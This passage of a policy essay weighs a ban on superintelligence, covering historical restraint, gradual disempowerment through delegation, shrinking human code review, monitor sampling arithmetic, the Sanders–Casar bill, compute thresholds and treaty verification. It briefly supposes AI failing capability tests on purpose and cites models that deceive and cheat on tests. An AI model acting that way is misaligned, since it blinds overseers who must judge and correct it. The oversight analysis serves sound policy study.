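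Grace also questioned whether the contest over AI is an arms race, since the winner of an arms race gets something worth having. She argued that if whoever finishes first probably dies along with everyone else, a country that understands this has no reason to race and would do better to explain the danger to the others. Her argument describes the third row of the game. Whether it also describes the real world depends on how large the risk is, and informed people disagree enormously about that, as the estimates of Carlsmith and Soares show.

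Neither argument is conclusive. Bostrom's conjecture allows for a very long delay, and most of Grace's examples involve technologies that offered far smaller rewards than superintelligence is expected to.

### Three cases of restraint

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists around the world to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms, because they feared that altered bacteria might spread drug resistance or cancer. Scientists complied, although nobody had yet been harmed. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned the agreement into guidelines the following year. The dangers turned out to be smaller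 than Berg had feared, regulators relaxed the rules, and by 1982 companies were selling human insulin made by bacteria.

Asilomar is the closest parallel to Amodei's plan, since researchers paused their own work, wrote rules and then resumed. It is a poor model for a ban because the pause lasted less than a year, and it held at a time when a few funding bodies could decide what most laboratories did and companies had little money at stake.

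Restraint over human germline editing has lasted longer. Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that the resulting person can pass on to children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to protect them from HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Dozens of countries forbid the practice, and his announcement did not set off a race to copy him. But the rules did not stop He, and most of the world learned of the experiment only after the twins were born. If a developer of superintelligence broke the rules in the same way, others might find out too late to correct it.

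Sanders prefers to cite the 1987 nuclear treaty in which Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them, and each let the other's inspectors watch. This shows that bitter rivals can give up weapons they value. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

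Reagan and Gorbachev were reducing arsenals that both countries already had, and each kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence would have to prevent something no country has built yet. A closer nuclear parallel is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place, and tested its own bomb in 1949. A ban on superintelligence would avoid that problem if the two sides agreed to it before either succeeded in building one, because neither would be asking the other to accept a monopoly.

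| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Germline editing | US–Soviet missiles, 1987 | Superintelligence, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | A modest number of laboratories | Potentially many fertility clinics and laboratories | Two governments | A handful of companies, mostly in two countries |
| Profit from going ahead | Small at the time | Modest so far | Little; the gain was military | Potentially enormous, and military too |
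| Visibility of violations | Low, though scientists publish | Low until a child is born, and sometimes after | High for missiles and their bases | Large data centres are visible, but research inside them is not |
| Clarity of harm | Speculative | Clear risk to the child | Obvious since Hiroshima | Disputed |
| Result | Under a year's pause, then rules | A norm that one scientist is known to have broken | A class of missiles eliminated for decades | Short voluntary delays |

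Profit is the biggest reason superintelligence is harder to give up than embryo editing or medium-range missiles. Karpf reports that Anthropic, before selling shares to the public, boasted of a possible market worth $30 trillion. Nobody had a comparable incentive to edit embryos or keep the missiles. The military motive makes restraint harder still. A government that believes Trump's claim that whoever wins superintelligence wins will not be satisfied just because its companies lose no more money than their rivals.

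The harm could become clearer. The attack on Hugging Face injured no one, but it changed Amodei's mind about the pace of AI. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity might not keep control of a system 1,000 times smarter than people. A worse incident might also persuade governments, moving them from the first row of the game to the second or third. Berg's colleagues didn't need a disaster to persuade them, but they had much less to lose by waiting.

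The main thing in favour of restraint is that there are few builders, and this may not last. A ChinaTalk article describes two hypothetical developers who are equally good, one of which waits a few months and buys the same training material for a tenth of the price. Chinese companies keep up with American ones this way today. If the price keeps falling, companies in other countries could do the same, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would no longer cover everyone able to build superintelligence.

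## How control can be handed over without a decision

Laws, treaties and pauses need a specific act to forbid, such as training or launching a model. But people could also lose control through thousands of smaller choices that nobody would think to put to a vote. A hospital lets AI draw up its rotas, a bank lets it decide on loans, and a ministry lets it answer letters from the public. Each choice saves money or improves the service, and no parliament debates whether AI should run the country. If one eventually does, the staff who knew how to do the work may have left.

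*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument, contrasting a gradual loss of control with a sudden takeover. It argues that large institutions have served people so far partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do their work and their thinking, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI takes over the work, institutions could drift away from what people want even if no AI system ever disobeys anyone.

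### Economy, culture and state

A firm that replaces its bookkeepers with AI cuts its costs, and its competitors must then do the same or charge more. The bookkeepers had some influence over the firm because they could quit, strike or refuse to falsify the accounts. Their wages also gave them some influence over other firms, which wanted their business. If AI could do nearly every job more cheaply, most people would lose their pay and both kinds of influence. Firms would still serve whoever had money to spend, which might no longer include most people.

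People have always been both the makers of culture and its audience. A song or a political idea spreads only if people find it worth passing on, which gives them limited protection against ideas that harm those who hold them. A lonely man who talks to an AI companion every evening gets something he wants, and so does a newspaper that has AI write its summaries. But once AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read, an idea can spread widely without doing its readers any good.

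By automating tax collection, benefits and policing one office at a time, a government could unintentionally become as independent of its people as the ruler Dean Ball fears. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or other resources, needs little tax from its citizens and so has less reason to bargain with them. A government that lived on taxes from data centres might not need to bargain with its citizens either.

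Kulveit and colleagues argue that a failure in one of these institutions can spread to the others. Voters could elect a government to restrain firms that had stopped serving people, but rich firms can lobby that government, and AI-written media can shape what voters ask of it.

Still, people who aren't economically useful can keep their influence. Most pensioners do no paid work, and governments court them because they vote. Norway was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and remains one. Strong institutions can apparently outlast the needs that helped to create them. But in both cases the judges, officials and police who make a vote count are people, and anyone who wanted to ignore an election would need their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society in which that cooperation is no longer needed. Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's tasks suggests that AI would have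 to become much better at ordinary work before any country reached that point.

### How much people have already delegated

The most detailed figures on delegation come from Anthropic, which uses its own product more heavily than most companies use AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attributes to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code the company was merging to production as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company considers this figure conservative because its attribution has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

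People still set the goals and review the results, so a company can delegate most of its coding to AI and keep control. But they have far more to review. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but somebody still has to read all that code. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

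Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI research Claude "leads". It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. "Leads" is AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August, compared with less than 1% in February, and that none had reached AL5. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the starting figure at 1% in March.)

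By this definition, a person is still in charge of everything Claude leads. But the scale doesn't measure how closely that person is watching, so an engineer who reads every line and one who skims the summary would both count as supervising. Anthropic built the index from its own records, including Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check it. METR's study of the company that autumn found researchers used Claude mainly as an assistant rather than a replacement for their own work, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

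Other organisations have delegated much less. A study in *Science* found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions it examined from US programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site (cited in Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software development dominated the use of agents early in 2026, with very little use in other sectors. Programming shows what delegation can look like, but other work may not follow, because few jobs produce something a computer can test within seconds.

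### When output outgrows review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes that a colleague normally reads before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then its developers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

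| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People were reviewing more code than before, but a smaller share of the total. The number of pull requests grew to about three times what it had been, and the share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, so roughly nine times as many pull requests had no human review.

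The company had set a goal for output, and its measure of success did not reflect the change in who checked the code. Late in the study, managers did decide to start sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, but they did so to keep up with the volume, not because anyone had concluded that people should read less of the code. At least one company has openly chosen to remove human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

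The code did not visibly get worse at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weaker evidence against slow damage, because these measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

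### Two thirds unseen

Suppose 30,000 agents each make one consequential decision an hour, and 1,000 reviewers can each check ten. The reviewers can check only 10,000 of the 30,000 decisions, so two thirds go unchecked. Checking everything would take 3,000 reviewers, or 6,000 if the number of agents doubled.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or about 45 per agent per hour, so the example assumes that only one decision in 45 matters.

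If the reviewers choose their 10,000 decisions at random, they will probably catch a mistake that an agent repeats. If the agent makes the same mistake ten times, the chance that they miss all ten is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. But they have a two in three chance of missing a single disastrous act, and if they review decisions after the agent has acted, they may be too late to undo it.

Automated review can direct human reviewers to the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose the reviewers can check 10,000 of 30,000 decisions, and 30 of the 30,000 are seriously wrong. If they check at random, they will find about ten of the bad ones. If an AI monitor reads all the decisions and passes on the 10,000 most suspicious, and these include nine in ten of the bad ones, the reviewers will find 27.

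They now depend on the monitor, and they can't learn what it has missed from the decisions it refers to them. They would have to sample the 20,000 decisions it let through. With an extra 1,000 random checks an hour, they would find three or four missed cases a day. If the monitor caught only half of the bad decisions, they would find about 18 a day. A day or two of sampling would therefore be enough to distinguish a good monitor from a poor one, unless the work is too difficult for them to judge. A monitor trained in the same way as the agents may also share their blind spots.

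Anthropic already relies on this kind of filter. According to Mint, software screens every action its agents take, usually within seconds, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system checks completed work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person, which may be enough if they are read carefully and the software selects the right ones.

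The company found in a test that an automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool is clearly useful, but it would have missed the rest. Such tools also may not reduce anyone's workload. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't.

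### What it would cost to take control back

People have always delegated. Shareholders don't read their company's contracts and voters don't read customs forms, but both can replace the people in charge, because other managers and ministers are available and the staff will usually cooperate with whoever comes next. Delegating to AI is equally safe if people can take the work back without more disruption or expense than they are willing to accept.

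In April 2026, the company studied by He and colleagues could still have restored human review with modest changes. To return to human review of 89% of pull requests, people would have had to review about 31% more of them, or the company could have produced about 24% fewer. Restoring the old share of reviews with written comments would have required larger changes, either 86% more of those reviews or 46% fewer pull requests. A company could make changes this large after a serious failure, as long as it still employed people who understood the code.

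A firm that hires fewer junior staff because of AI may have no experienced staff ten years later to take the work back. The share of junior staff among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between January 2025 and June 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, though the company was also growing quickly and AI may not be the only cause. Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers for a report described in HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*. Only two had laid people off because of automation, but about two thirds had cut hiring and cited AI as the reason. Cutting hiring draws less protest than layoffs do.

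Slow change does leave time to correct this. A law firm in the same report noticed early that its junior lawyers were getting less practice because AI wrote the first drafts. It now has junior and senior lawyers correct the drafts together, which costs little. Whole societies find it harder to change course. Towns came to depend on the car because each family that bought one was better off. Buses lost passengers, shops moved to the edge of town, and eventually giving up the car would have meant rebuilding the town. Dutch cities began to change course in the 1970s, while many people still cycled, but most towns elsewhere did not.

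*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could well interrupt it, because angry people would still have votes and governments would still employ human police and soldiers. This is a good reason to doubt that the handover would run to completion. It is less reassuring if the damage is hard to see, as it was at the software company, where output looked excellent throughout.

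Competition could also favour well-supervised systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because a bank loses money if its AI approves bad loans. But the bank's customers are paying for reliability, which requires human control only while people improve the result. Business Today reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Removing the wait could cut a session to as little as a fifth of its length. On some teams, reading all of Claude's output from interactive sessions could fill more than half the working week, according to a Russian account of the same study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). If the work is just as good without people, competition favours removing them to save this time.

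A firm that handed control to AI and later took it back would bear the cost alone unless regulation made its rivals pay it too. Large airliners carry two pilots because regulators require it of every airline, although automation does most of the flying. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar rules for AI, including human oversight of important decisions and taxes on the revenue AI generates, but regard oversight rules as stopgaps. As AI improves, such rules will cost more, and companies and governments will press harder to relax them.

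### A ban that everyone obeys

Sanders asked whether people want to *develop* a superintelligence. If every legislature banned its development and every developer obeyed, hospitals, banks and ministries could still hand their work to permitted systems. Anyone could switch off one of these systems, but switching off all of them would stop wages, deliveries and tax collection. People would then have lost the practical ability to stop or redirect AI, even though no one had built what the law forbids. The Sanders–Casar bill also covers AI capable enough to disempower humanity, but in this case no single system would have done so.

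A ban would still limit how far gradual disempowerment could go. As long as no AI can match people at most kinds of work, employers and governments will need people, and people will keep the influence this gives them. This is a reason to set the ban's threshold low, because a law that banned only systems far beyond human ability would permit AI that did every job as well as people do, which is enough for gradual disempowerment.

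Limiting delegation itself requires rules about how organisations use AI. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which code changes can be made without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. A ministry could go further and run one of its services without AI for a week each year, much as hospitals test their backup generators. If the staff couldn't manage, the ministry would learn what it would need to take the work back while it still employed people who remembered how.

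## What a ban would have to define and enforce

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so lawmakers who want to ban it must define it in advance. The definition has to be clear enough for engineers to know when they must stop and for inspectors to check whether they have stopped.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 together with its poll of Americans, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence but leaves others to define and enforce it. The prohibition would last at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for research that led to today's AI. The Statement has no legal force and specifies no penalties.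 Its two conditions are minimums, so governments could keep the prohibition even after both were met.

Scientists are some way from such a consensus. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences. If AI came to outperform people at every task, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The Statement doesn't specify how far that share would have to fall, or which scientists' views would count.

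Dean Ball complained at the time that the Statement was too vague to become policy. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that people can agree on a goal before anyone has worked out how to reach it. Most campaigns do begin that way, but legislators still have to write the ban, and its wording will determine whether it stops superintelligence, most of AI or nothing.

Legislators in two countries have now tried to ban superintelligence. In one of them, Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in September 2026, which would prohibit its development. A speaker for the bill, quoted by Pinsent Masons, argued from national security and called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans. Sobel's is a private member's bill, meaning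 the government did not put it forward, and few such bills become law without the government's help. A British ban would affect at least one leading developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but the company could move the work abroad.

The Sanders–Casar bill is much more detailed than the Statement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence.

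### What the American bill would forbid

The definition changed within three weeks. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September covered AI able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The bill they introduced on 23 September applies to AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to the press release carried by the Orlando Advocate.

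The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" matters most for AGI. The earlier wording would have outlawed a system that equalled people at every kind of work but surpassed them at none, and the new wording leaves that system outside the permanent ban. If GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI, as OpenAI's president suggested it might, the earlier wording would have made it illegal. The new wording is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence, but it gives less protection against the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

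A ban on AI that "exceeds" human performance in most domains would also have to specify which people to compare it with. Suppose a regulator tests a model on 100 kinds of work, and it beats the typical adult at 80 of them, a trained specialist at 45 and the best person in the world at 10. The model would be illegal if the ban used the typical adult as its standard, but legal if it used specialists or the best person in the world.

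American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, so a vague definition is a serious problem for a bill that threatens prison. LawAI, a legal research institute, makes the best case for going ahead anyway in its comments on a California report. It argues that the characteristics regulators care about are usually matters of degree, in AI as elsewhere, and governments set thresholds regardless. Drunk-driving laws, for example, set a limit of 0.08% blood alcohol, though nobody becomes a dangerous driver at exactly that level. But police can measure blood alcohol, and there is no agreed measure of general cognitive ability. Somebody would have to choose which tasks to test and which people to compare the model with, and those choices would largely determine what the law banned.

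The bill also bans any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its general ability. Testers can't safely test this directly, so they would have to infer it from skills they can measure, such as hacking or persuasion. A system capable of disempowering humanity might be able to fail those tests on purpose. A system's abilities also depend on the access people give it, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress, so a model that was harmless in a sealed laboratory might meet the definition once it was connected to a bank.

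The bill lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics" to catch dangerous systems earlier. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

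Precursors are easier to test for than superintelligence because some of them already exist, but that also makes them hard to ban. Any chatbot that can write dialogue for a con man has, in a sense, the capacity to deceive. A rule against that capacity would outlaw nearly every language model on the market, while a rule against models that *tend* to deceive their users would need a test that the models couldn't recognise as a test. Self-modification is just as hard to define. Claude doesn't rewrite itself, but by Anthropic's own measure it already leads about a quarter of the research that goes into its successors. Regulators would have to decide whether that counts as AI developing new AI, and that definition would probably have greater financial consequences than any other part of the regulations.

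### The pause, the department and the penalties

The pause would apply to a wider class of systems than the permanent ban. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover "advanced" AI, meaning any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

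That makes the length of the pause depend on people who may want it longer or shorter. A Congress that disliked AI could keep the pause going for years by withholding money for staff, while a president who disliked the pause could quickly fill the posts with people who would write weak rules. Even a government acting in good faith might struggle to fill the posts, because few agencies are ever fully staffed. The Department of Homeland Security began work about three months after the law that created it, but mostly by absorbing 22 existing agencies. An AI department would have to recruit many of its experts from companies that pay far more than the government.

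After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* from Tom's Guide.

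Checking plans before training has a clear advantage over checking products before sale, because a rule about releases would not have applied to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But a plan describes what a developer expects to build, and developers often can't predict a model's abilities. The department would also have to monitor training, which its mandate to watch frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" would allow.

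Certain company decision-makers, and individuals working on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they violated the law recklessly. The sponsors compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway, so an executive could not avoid punishment by showing that she was unsure whether her model would exceed the legal limit. Companies would therefore have good reason to stay well within it.

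Companies would face what the bill's sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this means forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. No fine could be a stronger deterrent, but dissolving a company doesn't delete its models. The bill also lets the government seize intellectual property and assets connected with a violation, so officials could end up with the system the law prohibits. The department would therefore supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which would work only if nobody in government decided the system was too useful to destroy.

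The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls. The AI department would work with the State Department on the agreements. The bill doesn't make the American pause depend on an international agreement, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory pause without one.

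The bill has little chance of becoming law in its present form. It was still in committee in early November, and the Los Angeles Times reported when it was introduced that Congress had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce theirs, and committees would start over. Even if a new Congress passed it, Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Any later Congress could also repeal the law, despite the word "permanent."

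### A threshold that shrinks

Unlike superintelligence, 10²⁵ operations is a quantity that a developer can calculate before training begins. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for each of its adjustable numbers (parameters) and each token of text it reads:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the threshold of 10²⁵, so the pause would not cover it. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would take just over 10²⁵ operations, and the developer would have to stop.

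The bill's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, about half of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. Developers could still train small and specialised systems, but they could not train a new general model on the scale of GPT-4, which is already more than three years old. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold only to decide which general models carry extra safety duties.

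But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that reaching a given level of ability takes about a third as many operations as it did a year earlier. At that rate, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ in three years. If the number fell sixfold a year, it would take 10²⁵ ÷ 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²².

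| Years from now | Operations needed if the requirement falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

This has already happened to the bill's threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a fifth of GPT-4's total, and was much better at mathematics. A company could train a similar model during the pause without breaking the law.

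Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year to match the fall in the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. If they cut it threefold a year and the requirement also fell threefold, the law would keep covering models of the same ability. If the requirement fell sixfold a year, then after three years a developer could legally use eight times as many operations as it would then need to reach the original level. If the requirement fell less than threefold a year, the law would start to cover weaker models that lawmakers had not meant to restrict.

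Annual adjustment also can't keep up with sudden advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar advance soon after an annual adjustment might leave the threshold two years out of date.

Lowering the training threshold does nothing about existing models. Developers can often make these models more capable by giving them better tools, training them on another model's answers or letting them reason for longer before they reply. The extra reasoning happens after training, so it doesn't count toward the threshold.

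Lowering the threshold also brings the law closer to covering ordinary people's computers. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, one that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over six years. If it falls sixfold each year, that would take less than four. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous, and that policing them might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

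A compute threshold therefore works best as a first filter. A regulator can use it to identify the few projects to examine this year, but tests of what the models can do have to settle the remaining questions. The threshold can't define superintelligence, and the American bill doesn't use it for that.

### How China and the United States could check each other

A treaty between rivals has to rely on each side being able to see what the other is doing, because it lacks the police and courts that enforce a national law. Scher and colleagues, who work with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have designed such a treaty around the United States and China. The two countries would run it through a joint executive council and bring in as many other countries as possible. The researchers think a third country would otherwise catch up, probably within a couple of years.

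Their limits are much stricter than the American bill's. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would need neither. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could keep building specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Governments can check compliance with the treaty mainly because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Governments would first find existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence services and whistleblowers, and then track each new chip from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous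 access to the chips until engineers had developed tamper-resistant devices that could report what a chip was doing.

The limit of 16 chips makes sense given the limits on training. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice, so 16 of them do about 6.4 × 10¹⁵. Somebody with 16 hidden chips would pass the monitored threshold of 10²² operations in 18 days, but would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴, and few people would try. However, if training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could match the ability of today's 10²⁴ model in 67 days.

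For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. If nobody finds better methods, the thresholds will stay meaningful without being lowered every year. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would forbid. To detect forbidden research, governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

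Verification is weakest for research. A data centre needs power lines and cooling, but two colleagues can discuss a better training method on a walk. Experiments below the monitored threshold would be legal and would look much like permitted work. A government that wanted to cheat could move its best researchers to a military institute and tell inspectors that they worked on radar. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea and don't claim that their methods would catch everything.

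Hidden chips are the other serious weakness. Suppose the world has the equivalent of ten million H100s. Even if inspectors found 99.9% of them, the remaining 10,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Scher and colleagues likewise write that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A cluster of 10,000 would use perhaps 14 megawatts, little enough to hide on a large industrial site. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding it if the treaty began soon, before governments had built secret facilities.

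Even in a monitored data centre, inspectors may find it hard to tell whether chips are running an existing model, which the treaty allows, or training a larger one, which it forbids. In much of modern training, developers have a model attempt problems, score the attempts and adjust the model, and the attempts look a lot like ordinary use.

If inspectors found a violation, the treaty's members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then try other ways to disrupt the project. That might work against a small country. Neither the United States nor China could easily force the other to stop, so verification would mainly give them warning. Each could keep to the agreement knowing that it would probably learn in time if the other didn't. In the two-state game, that confidence makes stopping worthwhile when the risks are moderate. But the treaty leaves existing chips in place,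 so a country that broke the agreement might need only a short time to build something dangerous. Destroying the chips and the factories could extend that time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose the milder design to make the treaty more politically viable and let people keep using existing AI.

### What a ban would cost

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" in a statement (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families.

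When Casar presented the bill almost three weeks later, he said it would not pause all AI and that he was excited about the technology's medical potential. Specialised medical systems rarely need 10²⁵ operations, and most businesses have barely begun to use existing models, so much of AI's benefit would remain available during a pause. But some would be lost, because the general models that worry Sanders can also read thousands of papers and plan experiments, and the bill would hold back better ones. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI among the drawbacks of their treaty.

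Whether the loss is worth it depends on how much danger a pause removes. If a five-year pause lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the world's roughly eight billion people on average. To match that, faster AI would have to prevent 16 million deaths in each of those five years, about a quarter of all deaths worldwide. If the pause lowered the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, faster AI would need to prevent just 160,000 deaths a year, and Castro could easily be right. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for the pause, and the poverty and non-fatal illness that AI might relieve, which would weaken it.

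Another objection is that nobody can show a superintelligence to be safe without building one, so a ban that waits for proof would never end. Regulators do license new types of nuclear reactor before anyone has built them, based on calculations and tests of their parts. They can do this because physicists understand reactors very well, but no comparable theory exists for AI.

Scher and colleagues would lift their ban once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and agreed on methods that worked. They would also require strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. Researchers could build that record by studying today's models, which already deceive, cheat on tests and break into computers. But a method that works on these models might fail on a far more capable one, and researchers could only find out by testing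 it on such a system. The objection is therefore right that complete proof can't come before the system is built. Somebody would eventually have to take a risk, and the ban would determine how small that risk was by then and who had agreed to it.

Scher and colleagues also consider whether a brief pause would be enough if AI systems did the alignment research. They accept that this might work if developers were much more careful than they are now, but they wouldn't rely on it, because AI systems capable enough to solve alignment may be too capable to be safe.

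A ban could also concentrate power. The treaty would gather chips in a few places, monitor their use and track researchers, all of which an authoritarian government would find useful. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of the first superintelligence. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict the publication of some nuclear research. The reply is persuasive if superintelligence is near. If it is decades away, or impossible, people would live under the surveillance and gain little from it. The problem would return at the end of the ban, because whoever ran the internationally monitored project would control the only superintelligence.

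### Rules that stop short of a ban

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". Several such approaches have been proposed.

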